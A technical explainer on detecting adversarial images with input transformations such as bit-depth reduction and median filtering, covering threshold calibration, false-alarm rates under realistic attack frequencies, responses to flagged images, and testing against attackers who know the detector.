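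Reducing MNIST images to 1-bit colour barely alters clean digits, because they are already nearly black and white. If an attack shifts a black background pixel by 0.3, the pixel stays below 0.5 and rounds back to black. The threshold can therefore be as low as 0.0005, so the detector raises an alarm when as little as 0.03% of the probability moves between classes.

Transformation strength and threshold have to be set together. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares each radiological image with a noisy copy and reports that raising the noise level and the threshold together increases both detections and false alarms. A higher threshold alone reduces both, so the stronger noise must have the larger effect. With the 3x3 median filter on CIFAR-10, the higher threshold had the larger effect, and detection fell.

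### Setting the threshold with adversarial examples

Liu and colleagues choose the threshold that maximizes the detection rate multiplied by the share of clean images passed. This rule requires adversarial examples as well as clean images, and it sets no limit on false alarms. A threshold that detects 80% of attacks and flags 5% of clean images scores 0.760. One that detects 90% and flags 15% scores 0.765, so the rule selects it even though it triples the number of false alarms. The choice also depends on the mix of attacks in the training set, which here contained equal numbers of Carlini-Wagner, FGSM and BIM examples. A different threshold would be better for a defender who later faces mostly BIM attacks.

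Xu and colleagues considered choosing the threshold with the highest overall accuracy, as they had in an earlier note, but rejected this approach. Most images that a real system receives are clean, so a detector can score well on a balanced test and still raise too many false alarms to be usable.

### Combining transformations by the highest score

Different transformations catch different attacks. On MNIST, 1-bit colour detects 97.9% of successful BIM examples and the 2x2 median filter only 27.7%. For the $L_0$ version of Carlini-Wagner aimed at the next class, 1-bit colour detects 55.6% and the median filter 82.2%, because rounding does not undo a change from black to white. A defender who doesn't know the attack can use both and keep the higher score:

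$$d_{\text{joint}}(x) = \max\big(d_1(x),\, d_2(x),\, \dots\big)$$

The joint score is the highest of the individual scores, so one transformation that undoes the attack is enough to raise an alarm. But a clean image's joint score also comes from whichever transformation harms it most. A clean photograph that scores 0.1 after rounding, 0.2 after non-local means and 1.3 after the median filter gets a joint score of 1.3. Three detectors that each flag 5% of clean images could together flag up to 15%.

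To keep the joint rate at 5%, the defender has to raise the threshold. The joint score is never lower than any separate score, so its threshold must be at least as high as the highest separate threshold. The best combinations Xu and colleagues found gave these results.

| Dataset | Transformations | Joint threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1-bit colour, 2x2 median | 0.0029 | 98.15% | 3.98% |
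| CIFAR-10 | 5-bit colour, 2x2 median, non-local means 13-3-2 | 1.1402 | 84.53% | 4.93% |
| ImageNet | 5-bit colour, 2x2 median, non-local means 11-3-4 | 1.2128 | 85.94% | 8.33% |

The combination helps most on MNIST, where the better of the two transformations detects 90.3% by itself. On CIFAR-10 it adds almost nothing to the 83.6% that the median filter detects alone. It catches about one more FGSM example, three more from DeepFool and one more from Carlini-Wagner. The gain is small because five-bit colour and non-local means need thresholds of only 0.33 and 0.29 when used separately, but in the joint detector both have to exceed 1.14, the threshold the median filter needs, so most of the detections they could add are lost.

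On ImageNet the joint detector detects 64.4% of BIM images, compared with 42.2% for the median filter. It also flags 8.33% of clean test images, well above the target, so some of the gain may come from a threshold that was too low. Part of the excess could be due to chance, since the threshold depended on only about 450 images. Selecting the best of several combinations may have added to it, since choosing by detection rate tends to favour a combination whose threshold happened to come out low.

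The shared threshold may also explain why the best combination on ImageNet includes 5-bit colour, which detects only 60.6% of attacks by itself, instead of 3-bit colour, which detects 75.1%. Three-bit colour needs a threshold of 1.44, and including it would have raised the threshold for the other two transformations to that level.

Xu and colleagues used one threshold for simplicity and expected separate thresholds to work better. A defender could divide the 5% false-alarm rate equally among three transformations, giving each the threshold that 1.67% of clean images exceed. The total would be at most 5%, which it would reach if no clean image exceeded more than one threshold. On CIFAR-10, a score of 0.5 from rounding might then trigger an alarm, while the same score from the median filter would not.

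### The cost of fewer false alarms

Five false alarms per hundred clean images is a lot for many uses. Xu and colleagues compared their detector with MagNet, which uses a trained network to clean the image, by raising their thresholds until both detectors had the same false positive rate.

| Dataset | False positive rate | Joint detector | MagNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.98% | 98.15% | not reported |
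| MNIST | 0.40% | 78.75% | 95.61% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.93% | 84.53% | not reported |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.28% | 61.88% | 50.46% |

On MNIST, the stricter setting reduces false alarms by a factor of ten but raises the share of missed attacks from 1.85% to 21.25%. On CIFAR-10, it reduces false alarms to about a quarter and raises missed attacks from 15.47% to 38.12%. This detector's AUC on CIFAR-10, a measure of overall separation, is 0.957, but it does not show how quickly detection falls at low false positive rates.

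These stricter figures are also less certain. With about 500 clean MNIST test images, a rate of 0.40% is two images, and 1.28% on CIFAR-10 is about seven. The threshold then depends on a few unusual images, and another sample could move it considerably.

### Requiring two detectors to agree

The maximum rule raises an alarm if any transformation does. *HAWKEYE*, a manuscript from around 2020, proposes the opposite for detectors that already catch nearly all attacks, which is to raise an alarm only if both of two detectors do. If their errors were independent, both the detection rates and the false positive rates would multiply. Two detectors that each catch 95% of attacks and flag 10% of clean images would give:

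| Rule | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Either detector raises an alarm | 99.75% | 19% |
| Both detectors raise an alarm | 90.25% | 1% |

Each of the two detectors compares an image with a copy that has fewer brightness levels. It subtracts one image's logits from the other's and passes the result to a small classifier trained to tell clean images from adversarial ones. The network version usually trains on 10,000 images of each kind. A simpler version, which fits a bell curve to each group, needs far fewer. The differences cluster tightly on clean images but spread widely and unevenly across the classes on adversarial ones. A trained classifier can use this pattern, which is lost when the differences are reduced to a single distance.

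With the agreement rule, the reported false positive rates were 0.4% on FashionMNIST (small grey pictures of clothes), 7.3% on CIFAR-10 and 2.1% on ImageNet. The two detectors' errors were not independent. Against FGSM on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 4 brightness levels, the detectors flagged 11.4% and 30.3% of clean images. If their errors were independent, both would flag the same clean image 3.5% of the time, but the reported rate was about 7%. A clean image on which the classifier is unsure is likely to be flagged by both detectors, and requiring agreement does not help with such images.

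The headline rates also depend on the defender knowing the attack, because the experimenters trained a separate detector for each one. The false positive rate varied widely. For a Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10, the single detector that removed half the brightness levels caught 61.8% of adversarial examples and flagged 38.2% of clean images. Most tests on attacks that the detectors weren't trained on went well, but in one test on FashionMNIST, a pair of detectors trained on FGSM caught almost none of the examples from another attack.

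The manuscript reports a 21.3% false positive rate for feature squeezing on CIFAR-10, but that figure is not for the joint detector of Xu and colleagues. The comparison applied the L1 distance to logits instead of probabilities and squeezed images only by reducing brightness levels, without a median filter.

### Nine scores and a trained network

AdvJudge, a detector by Liu and colleagues, makes nine copies of an image and transforms each one differently. The transformations add noise, apply a maximum filter (which replaces each pixel with the brightest value around it), reduce the colour depth to 6 bits, remove the finest detail, shift the image by one pixel, flip it left to right, rotate it by -10 degrees, slant it, and enlarge it slightly. Each copy gives one KL score. A small network with four hidden layers of 64 units converts the nine scores into a number between 0 and 1, and the detector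 raises an alarm if this number exceeds 0.5.

A maximum rule would work badly here because the scores have different scales. The best threshold for each transformation used alone is 0.001 for 6-bit colour, 0.083 for the shift and 0.586 for the rotation, so a score of 0.3 is well above the threshold for the shift but below the one for the rotation. The network can learn a suitable scale for each transformation and which combinations of scores are typical of clean images.

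On the test set of 360 clean and 360 adversarial images, AdvJudge had a precision of 92% and a recall of 94%, or about 338 correct alarms and 29 false ones. Its false positive rate was therefore about 8%. The maximum filter, one of the two best single transformations, caught only 83% of the attacks and had a false positive rate of 15% by the same calculation. AdvJudge also raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.97. It had trained on the same three attacks, so these results don't show how well it would detect a new one.

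Liu and colleagues also examined a clean photograph that AdvJudge flagged with an output of 0.998. The next table compares the photograph's scores with the averages for clean images under the same transformations.

| Transformation | Score of the flagged photograph | Average clean score |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation, -10° | 2.232 | 0.205 |
| Left-right flip | 0.830 | 0.056 |
| Shift by 1 pixel | 0.804 | 0.030 |
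| Noise | 0.411 | 0.391 |

Noise changed the classifier's output for the photograph about as much as it does for any clean image, but moving the pixels changed it far more. To find which scores caused the alarm, Liu and colleagues used integrated gradients, a method that divides a network's output among its inputs. The flip contributed most, followed by the shift and the rotation. Rotation had the highest score but less influence because the network had learned that rotation scores are often high. Using nine transformations did not prevent the false alarm because several of them expose the same weakness, the classifier's sensitivity to where things are in the picture.

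The same analysis shows a risk of learned rules. On average, AdvJudge treats a high noise score as evidence that an image is clean. One possible reason is that an image sensitive to every disturbance is often just a difficult photograph, while FGSM examples react strongly to movement but barely more to noise than clean images do. However, Carlini-Wagner examples are usually very sensitive to noise, and AdvJudge passed one of them with an output of 0.154, mainly because its noise score was high (2.938).

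### Random copies and label votes

*AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026) also compares predicted labels, but it uses ten randomly altered copies of each image, made with flips, small warps, brightness changes, motion blur, covered patches and JPEG compression. Its flip score is the share of copies whose label differs from the original's, and its inconsistency score is the share whose label differs from the most common one among the copies.

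Suppose the classifier labels six copies "cat", three "dog" and one "fox". The inconsistency score is 0.4 whatever the original's label was. If the original was also labelled "cat", the flip score is 0.4 too, as might happen with a difficult clean photograph. If the original was labelled "dog", the flip score is 0.7, because seven of the ten copies have a different label. The gap between the two scores can therefore help to distinguish an attack from ordinary uncertainty.

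AEGIS adds the average uncertainty of the predictions and two measures of how similar the classifier's internal features remain. A final network turns the five numbers into evidence for "clean" or for one of five kinds of attack, and reports high uncertainty when the total evidence is small. A separately trained network examines the image directly before any of these steps. Boughdiri and colleagues report that the final network was trained only on clean images, but they don't explain how it learned to classify the attacks.

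On small photographs in 200 classes, the full system reached an AUC of 0.921. It reached 0.881 without the random copies, so they help, but much of the performance comes from the rest of the system. The only false alarm rate given, 3.8%, is for the network that examines the image directly, not for the whole system. The AUC doesn't provide the whole system's rate because it averages over all thresholds. If the scores of clean and adversarial images followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.921 would mean detecting about 64% of adversarial images at a 5% false alarm rate.

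## Measuring false alarms and deciding what to do with flagged images

A detector that flags 5% of clean images in an experiment may flag far more in use. The experimenters may have left out the images most likely to cause false alarms, or the photographs that arrive later may be noisier or more heavily compressed than those used to set the threshold. Even if the rate stays at 5%, it can be too high, because most systems receive far more clean images than attacks.

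### Which clean images the test includes

Tian and colleagues removed every clean image that the classifier mislabelled, both when training their detector and when testing it. They argued that images which are hard to classify even without an attack make it difficult to judge the detector. That is reasonable in a study of why the method works, but an operator can't remove these images without knowing the correct labels.

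The removed images are the ones most likely to cause false alarms, and figures from another detector show how much more likely. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) combines two tests. The first compares the classifier's prediction on an image with its predictions on a few transformed copies. The second checks whether the features inside the network are consistent from one layer to the next. The paper's CIFAR-10 classifier labelled 92.49% of clean images correctly. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean images, 88.70% of all clean images were both correctly labelled and unflagged. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

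| Clean images | Share of all clean images | Flagged, as a share of all clean images | False positive rate within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled | 92.49% | 3.79% | 4.1% |
| Mislabelled | 7.51% | 1.21% | 16% |
| All | 100% | 5.00% | 5.0% |

The detector was about four times as likely to flag a clean image if the classifier had mislabelled it. Leaving mislabelled images out of the test would have lowered the measured false alarm rate only from 5.0% to 4.1%, because this classifier makes few mistakes. If a classifier mislabelled 30% of clean images, and the detector flagged correctly labelled and mislabelled images at the same rates as before, a test without the mislabelled images would still give 4.1%, but the false alarm rate in use would be 7.7%.

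Experimenters can also select images in less obvious ways. In one test, Yun and colleagues added random noise to clean images and kept only those whose predicted label did not change. Their detector, set to flag 5% of clean images, flagged 4.5% of the kept images with noise of up to 8 brightness levels and 17.5% with noise of up to 32. Both figures leave out the images on which noise disturbed the classifier most, so the rates for all noisy images are probably higher.

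### Small samples and averages

Xu and colleagues measured a false positive rate of 8.33% on about 450 clean ImageNet photographs, which is roughly 37 false alarms. For a measured rate $p$ on $n$ images, the usual 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The margin of error here is 2.6 percentage points, so the actual false alarm rate is probably between about 6% and 11%, above the 5% target. Even after also allowing for chance in the threshold, a rate this high would occur only a few times in a hundred.

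A detector that raises no false alarms in a test may still have a nonzero false positive rate. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no false alarms in $n$ clean images is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. A detector that flags none of 500 clean images could therefore still have a false positive rate of 0.6%.

Yun and colleagues measured how much the size of the calibration set matters. They drew 100 random sets of each size, chose a threshold that gave a 5% false alarm rate on each set, and applied each threshold to the same 5,000 other images.

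| Clean images used to set the threshold | Average false positive rate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.25% | 2.00 points |
| 500 | 5.50% | 0.89 points |
| 1,000 | 5.31% | 0.59 points |
| 2,500 | 5.51% | 0.25 points |

With 100 calibration images, one threshold in twenty gave a false positive rate above 8.3%. The last row slightly understates how much the rate varies with larger sets. Each set of 2,500 came from the same pool of 5,000 images, so the sets overlapped heavily and produced similar thresholds. With 2,500 new images each time, the standard deviation of the false positive rate would be about 0.44 percentage points.

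The false alarm rate for some groups of images can also be much higher than the average. Suppose a detector flags 2% of the clean images in nine classes and 32% in the tenth. The average over ten equally common classes is 5%, but someone who mostly photographs the tenth class gets a false alarm on almost a third of their pictures. Such differences are likely because images in a class that the classifier often confuses with another tend to have small margins, and a transformation changes the labels of small-margin images most easily.

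Small tests can't reveal these differences. A CIFAR-10 test with 550 clean images has about 55 per class. If three of those 55 cause false alarms, the measured rate is 5.5%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 2% to 15%. The 450 ImageNet photographs cover at most 450 of the 1,000 classes.

### Photographs that differ from the calibration images

New photographs can be taken under different conditions from the ones used to set the threshold, and the transformation determines which differences matter. Photographs taken in dim light are noisy, and a median filter removes some of that noise, which may change the prediction. If the camera was tilted by 10 degrees, a detector that rotates images by 10 degrees either straightens the picture or doubles the tilt, either of which may change the prediction.

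Yun and colleagues tested their detector on clean CIFAR-10 images altered in five ordinary ways. They first used the threshold set on unaltered images, then set a new one for each type of alteration.

| Change to the clean images | False positive rate, original threshold | False positive rate, new threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Pixelation | 78.8% | 4.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 35.0% | 5.2% |
| Gaussian blur | 6.5% | 5.0% |
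| Brightness | 5.2% | 5.4% |
| Contrast | 4.7% | 4.5% |

The changes in brightness and contrast were mild, while the noise and pixelation were severe, so the table doesn't compare the five changes at equal strength. It does show that, without any attack, a detector's false alarms can rise from one clean image in twenty to nearly four in five.

JPEG compression had a similar effect on a detector for deepfakes, which are images that software has generated or altered to look real. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) tested a way to detect deepfakes with an added perturbation that hides them from deepfake classifiers. A small trained model decided whether to raise an alarm, using 24 measurements of how the classifiers' probabilities shift between an image and altered copies of it. The false positive rate was below 0.5% on deepfakes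 without the perturbation from the paper's own experiment.

On 24,404 images meant to represent real use, the false-alarm rate depended strongly on compression. It was 6.7% for images with an estimated JPEG quality of 90 or more, out of 100, and 87.2% for those below 50. Resaving a clean image at quality 50, 70 or 80 shifted the probabilities in almost the same pattern as an attack, while noise and blur produced less similar patterns. Yun and colleagues' detector, however, was very sensitive to noise, so a defender can't assume that a change harmless to one detector is harmless to another.

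Kaul and colleagues claim that their detector does not mistake natural changes for attacks. They support this with a collection of altered CIFAR-10 images that includes blur, fog, snow, pixelation and JPEG compression, but report results only for Gaussian noise. On the noisy images, the detector had a precision of 97% and a recall of 96%, which implies a false positive rate of about 3% if half the test images were adversarial. This is a good result for noise, but the deepfake study suggests that compression is the more important test.

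### Recalibrating the detector and monitoring alarms

Recalibration is cheap for a transformation detector because it requires no correct labels and no change to the classifier. The defender can proceed as follows:

1. Save a random sample of recent images from each camera or other source, without regard to whether the detector flagged them. A few thousand per source is enough for a target of 5%.
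2. Set a new threshold on half of the sample and measure the false positive rate on the other half.
3. Make adversarial examples from the new images and measure the detection rate again.

The sample may contain a few attacks, but they have little effect on the measured false alarm rate if attacks are rare. At one attack per 10,000 images, a sample of 5,000 images contains 0.5 attacks on average.

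The third step is easy to forget. In the table above, new thresholds brought every false positive rate back to about 5%, but Yun and colleagues don't report how many attacks on pixelated or noisy images the detector still caught. Since 79% of clean pixelated images exceeded the old threshold, the new one for those images must be much higher, so the detector probably misses more attacks.

Another experiment by Yun and colleagues shows how the choice of calibration images affects both detection and false alarms. The results are averages over 12 combinations of classifier and dataset. When they calibrated only on cropped images, they detected 96.1% of attacks but flagged 27% of flipped and 22% of noisy clean images. Calibrating on a mixture of cropped, flipped and noisy images reduced false alarms to between 4% and 6% on each kind, but detection fell to 88.4%. This detector can't be used in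 practice because one of its two measurements requires the unaltered original of each image.

Small differences between image collections may cause less trouble. *USAD* (2026) describes a detector that judges 50 images at a time. With a strict threshold set on CIFAR-10, it could also flag batches from CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of clean images made in the same style. With a threshold that flagged only 1% of the CIFAR-10.1 batches, it still caught almost all batches of PGD examples. But every image in those PGD batches was adversarial. If one image in 10,000 is an attack, 99.5% of batches contain none and nearly all the others contain just one.

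Between recalibrations, the operator can watch how often the detector raises an alarm. When attacks are rare, almost every alarm is false, so the share of images it flags is close to its false positive rate. A detector with a 5% false positive rate that receives 10,000 images a day should raise about 500 alarms a day, with a standard deviation of about 22. A day with 600 alarms suggests that something about the images has changed. Normal variation may be larger if many images come from the same scene, so it is better to measure it over a few weeks than to calculate it from the false positive rate. Counting alarms separately for each camera, predicted label and compression level helps to find the cause of a change.

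Such monitoring detects changes in the photographs but not a small number of attacks. Ten attacks in one day would add at most ten alarms, which is well within the normal variation.

### Why most alarms are false when attacks are rare

Suppose a system receives 1,000,000 images, of which 100 are adversarial. Its detector catches 85% of the adversarial images and flags 5% of the clean ones. It raises 85 true alarms and $0.05 \times 999{,}900 = 49{,}995$ false ones, so about 0.17% of the alarms, or one in 589, are real.

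In general, if a share $\pi$ of the images is adversarial, $D$ is the detection rate and $F$ the false positive rate, the precision (the share of alarms that are real) is

$$\frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F}$$

The next table keeps the same detector and changes only how common the attacks are.

| Share of images that are adversarial | True alarms per million images | False alarms per million images | Precision |
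|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 425,000 | 25,000 | 94.4% |
| 1% | 8,500 | 49,500 | 14.7% |
| 0.1% | 850 | 49,950 | 1.7% |
| 0.01% | 85 | 49,995 | 0.17% |

The first row is the usual laboratory test, with equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. Its precision of 94.4% depends mainly on the experimenters' choice of that even split. AdvJudge, the nine-score detector from the previous section, had a precision of 92% on such a test. If only one image in 10,000 were adversarial, AdvJudge's precision would be about 0.12% at the same detection and false positive rates.

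Tian and colleagues left out precision and recall partly because such measures change with the ratio of normal to adversarial images. That is a good reason to leave out precision, but they could still have reported the false positive rate, which doesn't depend on this ratio. Readers could then have worked out the precision for any share of adversarial images.

In the example, at least half of the alarms would be real only if the detector raised no more than 85 false alarms on the 999,900 clean images, a false positive rate of about 0.0085%. The strictest setting that Xu and colleagues tested, on MNIST, had a false positive rate of 0.40%, which is about 50 times too high, and it already missed a fifth of the attacks.

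Even checking such a low rate takes many images. Yun and colleagues rank the clean scores, much as Xu and colleagues did, and set the threshold at the $k$-th lowest of $n$, with

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable false positive rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With 1,000 scores and $\alpha = 5\%$, $k$ is 951, so 49 scores lie above the threshold. With $\alpha = 0.0085\%$, $k$ would be 1,001, and there is no such score. The rule then sets the threshold at infinity and the detector never raises an alarm. The smallest set that avoids this has nearly 12,000 clean images, and the threshold would then be the single highest score among them.

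### Consistency checks in cars and robots

False alarms are a bigger problem in video because a camera produces so many images. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), working at the chip maker Qualcomm, developed a detector for driving cameras. It runs two models on each image instead of transforming the image. One model draws boxes around cars, pedestrians and other objects, and the other marks each object's outline. The detector raises an alarm if the two outputs differ too much in which objects they show and where.

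The score is the harmonic mean of two shares, each calculated by dividing the number of matched objects by the number one of the models found. If the first model finds ten objects, the second finds eight, and seven match, the shares are 0.70 and 0.875 and the score is 0.78. A low score indicates an attack, so this detector raises an alarm when the score falls below its threshold.

On 1,000 clean photographs of traffic, the average score for one pair of models was 0.91. It fell to 0.10 when PGD attacked the first model and to 0.06 when it attacked the second. Chen and colleagues note that a threshold of 0.75 would still cause false alarms. They report AUCs of up to 99.9% but no false positive rate at a fixed threshold. Some pairs did worse because one model detected many objects that weren't there, even in clean photographs.

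The detector processes 20 images per second. At a false positive rate of 5%, it would raise one false alarm per second on average. Limiting false alarms to one per hour requires a rate of about 0.0014%, which is too low to confirm with a test on 1,000 photographs. Even if none of them caused an alarm, the true rate could be 0.3%, or one false alarm every 17 seconds. The alarms would come in clusters, because consecutive images show nearly the same scene. When Chen and colleagues tried the detector in a vehicle, it only recorded its alarms and did not affect the driving.

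A similar check exists for robots that predict future camera images before they act. *Attacking the Trusted Imagination* (2026) tested whether the predictions were consistent with the robot's own model. This test detected 62% of the weakest attacks and all attacks of the two stronger kinds, at a false positive rate of 5%. If a robot ran it once per second, it would raise about three false alarms per minute.

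### Rejecting the image or asking a person

The simplest response to an alarm is to reject the image. This stops the attack if the image is adversarial, but if the image is clean, the user gets no answer when the classifier would usually have given a correct one. In the example with a million images, the system rejects 588 clean images for each attack it stops. Rejection is therefore worthwhile only if a successful attack does more than 588 times as much harm as rejecting a clean image. That may be true for a door lock that recognises faces, but probably not for an app that sorts holiday photographs.

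Yun and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold according to how common attacks could be. They count a clean image as handled correctly if it gets the right label and no alarm, and an adversarial image if the detector flags it or the classifier still labels it correctly. For FGSM attacks on CIFAR-10, they recommend a false positive rate of 1% if at most 1% of images are attacks. When attacks make up 1%, the system then handles 91.6% of all images correctly, but by their own figures the classifier without a detector would handle 91.8%. The detector raises this percentage only when attacks exceed about 1.6% of images. This measure treats a missed attack and a false alarm as equally bad, which few defenders would accept.

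Rejection can also be temporary or apply to a sender. Xu and colleagues mention a drone that returns to its base after an alarm, and an online service that identifies malicious customers and blocks their images. A single alarm is not enough to block someone, because at a 5% false positive rate, a customer who sends 14 clean images has about an even chance of causing at least one. Many alarms from one customer are better evidence of malice, but a poor camera may also cause them.

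A person can look at the flagged images instead. The reviewer usually can't see the perturbation but can see that a picture of a cat is labeled "dog" and correct the label. The number of alarms makes this slow. At five seconds per image, checking 50,080 alarms takes about 70 hours and uncovers 85 attacks.

The reviewer also finds mistakes that the classifier made without any attack. In Yun and colleagues' results on clean CIFAR-10 images, the classifier had mislabelled 24% of the flagged images, compared with 7.5% of all clean images. At the same proportion, the 49,995 false alarms would include about 12,000 mislabelled images. These still count as false alarms, but correcting them improves the system. A defender who mainly wants to find such mistakes may not need a transformation, though. In Kalita and Singh's test, described in the section on rotation, the effect of mild transformations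 added almost no information about errors on clean images beyond the classifier's margin.

### Taking another image or using the copy's label

When an image is flagged, a car, drone or phone can take another picture. The new picture won't contain the perturbation if the attacker altered only the first digital image, but it will if the attacker altered the object itself. Chen and colleagues printed a stop sign with an adversarial pattern, and one of their two models missed it at both 25 and 20 metres. A second picture also helps little with clean images that are hard to classify, because the same object in the same light is likely to cause another false alarm. A website that receives an uploaded photograph may not be able to get a second picture.

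When the detector flags an image, the system could also accept the classifier's label for the transformed copy. This works well against many attacks. After the 2x2 median filter, Xu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier correctly labeled 77% of all attacked images, but far fewer of those made with BIM and FGSM.

Using the copy's label can turn a false alarm on a clean image into a wrong answer. With an L1 threshold of 1.14, the copy's label differs from the original in almost every alarm, so if the original was right, the copy's label is almost always wrong. If about three quarters of the false alarms are on correctly labelled images, as in Yun and colleagues' results, the system would replace some 38,000 correct labels with wrong ones to correct at most 85 attacks. It would also correct some of the 12,000 mislabelled images, but far too few to make up for this. Users would have no sign of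 the new errors, whereas they would know if an image had been rejected.

### Transforming every image without a detector

A system can avoid alarms by transforming every image and reporting only the label the classifier gives the transformed copy. This needs no threshold, but the transformation can cause errors on any clean image. On CIFAR-10, the 2x2 median filter lowers accuracy by 5.55 percentage points, which adds 55,500 errors per million clean images.

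The table compares this with the other options for a million images, 100 of which are attacks. It uses the median filter's accuracy figures and the detector from the example.

| Response | Result for the 100 adversarial images | Result for the 999,900 clean images |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100 wrong labels | About 51,600 wrong labels |
| Reject flagged images | 15 wrong labels, 85 rejected | 49,995 rejected, and no new wrong labels |
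| Smooth every image | About 23 wrong labels | About 107,100 wrong labels |

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2018), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, tried to reduce this problem by retraining the classifier on transformed images. They used ImageNet and a ResNet-50, which is about 76% accurate on clean, untransformed photographs. The table shows three of their methods. Cropping averages the predictions over 30 random parts of the photograph, each enlarged to full size. Total variation minimisation keeps a random half of the pixels and fills in the rest as smoothly as possible. Quilting rebuilds the photograph from small patches of clean pictures, chosen from a collection of a million patches.

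| Method | Accuracy on clean images | Extra errors per million clean images | Accuracy under BIM | Accuracy under Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping | 65.41% | About 106,000 | 43.89% | 41.06% |
| Total variation minimisation | 66.29% | About 97,000 | 40.99% | 48.41% |
| Quilting | 69.66% | About 63,000 | 33.22% | 30.51% |

The attacker in these tests had access to the retrained classifier but didn't know about the transformation. The perturbations were considerably larger than those in Xu and colleagues' study, with an $L_2$ norm about 6% of the image's. Attacks on the undefended classifier nearly always succeeded, so all three methods greatly improve accuracy on attacked images. But quilting loses 6.3 percentage points of accuracy on clean images to gain about 30 on Carlini-Wagner examples, so it raises overall accuracy only if more than about 17% of the images are attacks.

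Combining methods reduces the loss of accuracy on clean images. When Guo and colleagues averaged one prediction from quilting with ten from total variation minimisation, the ResNet-50 was 72.38% accurate on clean photographs and 63.99% accurate on Carlini-Wagner examples. The attacker in that test had only an ordinary ResNet-50, not the retrained one, which makes the defence look stronger. Even so, attacks would have to make up more than about 5% of the images before the gain in accuracy on them outweighed the loss of 3.6 points on clean ones. Each image also takes eleven passes through the classifier, while a simple transformation detector takes two.

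## Testing the detector against an attacker who knows it

Almost every detection rate so far comes from tests in which the attacker didn't know about the detector. The high disagreement scores in those tests are a side effect of how the attacks work. A photograph usually has a vast number of slightly altered versions that the classifier mislabels, and a test with PGD or Carlini-Wagner measures only how often the detector flags the ones these attacks produce. An informed attacker looks for a mislabeled version with a low score. For the four-pixel classifier, the uniformly darkened image is mislabeled and has a low score.

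In *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019) measured how much this matters for feature squeezing, the method of Xu and colleagues, by attacking a ResNet-101 on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In every row of this table, the threshold flagged 10% of clean images. The limits are in $L_\infty$, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Attacker | Limit | Detection rate, PGD | Detection rate, Carlini-Wagner |
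|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed | 0.03 | 75.8% | 33.6% |
| Uninformed | 0.1 | 67.2% | 2.0% |
| Informed | 0.1 | 0.2% | 0.0% |

When the attacker knew how the detector worked, the detection rate for PGD fell from 67.2% to 0.2%. When Yu and colleagues lowered the threshold until the detector flagged 20% of clean images, the rate rose only to 0.3%. Flagging 20% of images at random would have caught 20% of the attacks, so the informed attacker's images tended to score lower than clean ones.

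The Carlini-Wagner column also shows how much the perturbation limit matters. Xu and colleagues' detector, feature squeezing, caught over 90% of Carlini-Wagner examples on ImageNet, but those attacks searched for the smallest perturbation that worked. Yu and colleagues instead used the Carlini-Wagner penalty with a fixed limit, which moves the image much further past the decision boundary. With a limit of 0.1, feature squeezing missed 98% of these examples, even though the attacker knew nothing about the detector.

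### What a fair test has to state

A detection rate means little unless the researchers also report what the attacker knew, how large the perturbation could be, and what share of clean images the detector flagged at the same threshold.

An attacker may know the classifier, the transformation, the score and the threshold. If the detector makes random choices, the attacker may or may not know those too. The perturbation limit needs both a number and a norm, such as 0.3 in $L_\infty$.

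Without a limit on how much an image can be changed, an attacker can replace a cat with a dog. If the limit is too large, a claim to detect attacks within it isn't believable. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) describes an MNIST detector that was claimed to miss at most 5% of attacks with an $L_2$ size of up to 8.9. That is much more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could have turned one digit into another, and no detector could have told the result from a clean image.

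Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) add in *Learning to Verify* that experimenters should attack each detector directly, check that the perturbations stay within the limit, and report how often the attack succeeds. Otherwise a weak attack can make a detector look strong. Even when an informed attack fails, a better one might succeed, so the detection rate measured with it is an upper limit on the rate against the best possible attack.

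### The test on handwritten digits

Xu and colleagues tested their detector against an informed attacker, but only on MNIST. They adapted an attack by Warren He and co-workers, who had reported a 100% success rate against an earlier version of feature squeezing. The attack took about 20 seconds per digit, around 60 times as long as the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack. The table gives the share of 100 digits for which the attack both produced a wrong label and passed the detector.

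| Wrong label sought | No limit | Limit of 0.3 | Random filter, no limit | Random filter, further adapted attack, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 68% | 1% | 17.0% | 46.5% |
| The next class | 44% | 0% | 16.2% | 34.5% |
| The least likely class | 24% | 0% | 7.6% | 28.5% |

The detector's threshold was 0.0029, about a hundredth of the 0.3076 used in the version that He and co-workers had attacked. Xu and colleagues think that the lower threshold and their different classifier explain why the attack no longer succeeded every time. A lower threshold is harder for an attacker to stay under, but the same kind of detector needed a threshold above 1.1 on colour photographs.

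In the attacks without a limit, the largest change to a pixel averaged between 0.79 and 0.89, most of the way from black to white. Xu and colleagues argue that people would find many of the altered digits suspicious or unreadable, so they regard the second column, with its limit of 0.3, as the more realistic measure.

However, they obtained that column by cutting back the finished perturbations to 0.3. The attack had searched without a limit, so cutting back its results probably stopped many of them from working. A search limited to 0.3 from the start might have found other perturbations that worked. The figures of 1% and 0% therefore don't rule out small perturbations that pass the detector. The sample was also only 100 digits, so even with no successes, the true success rate could be as high as 3%.

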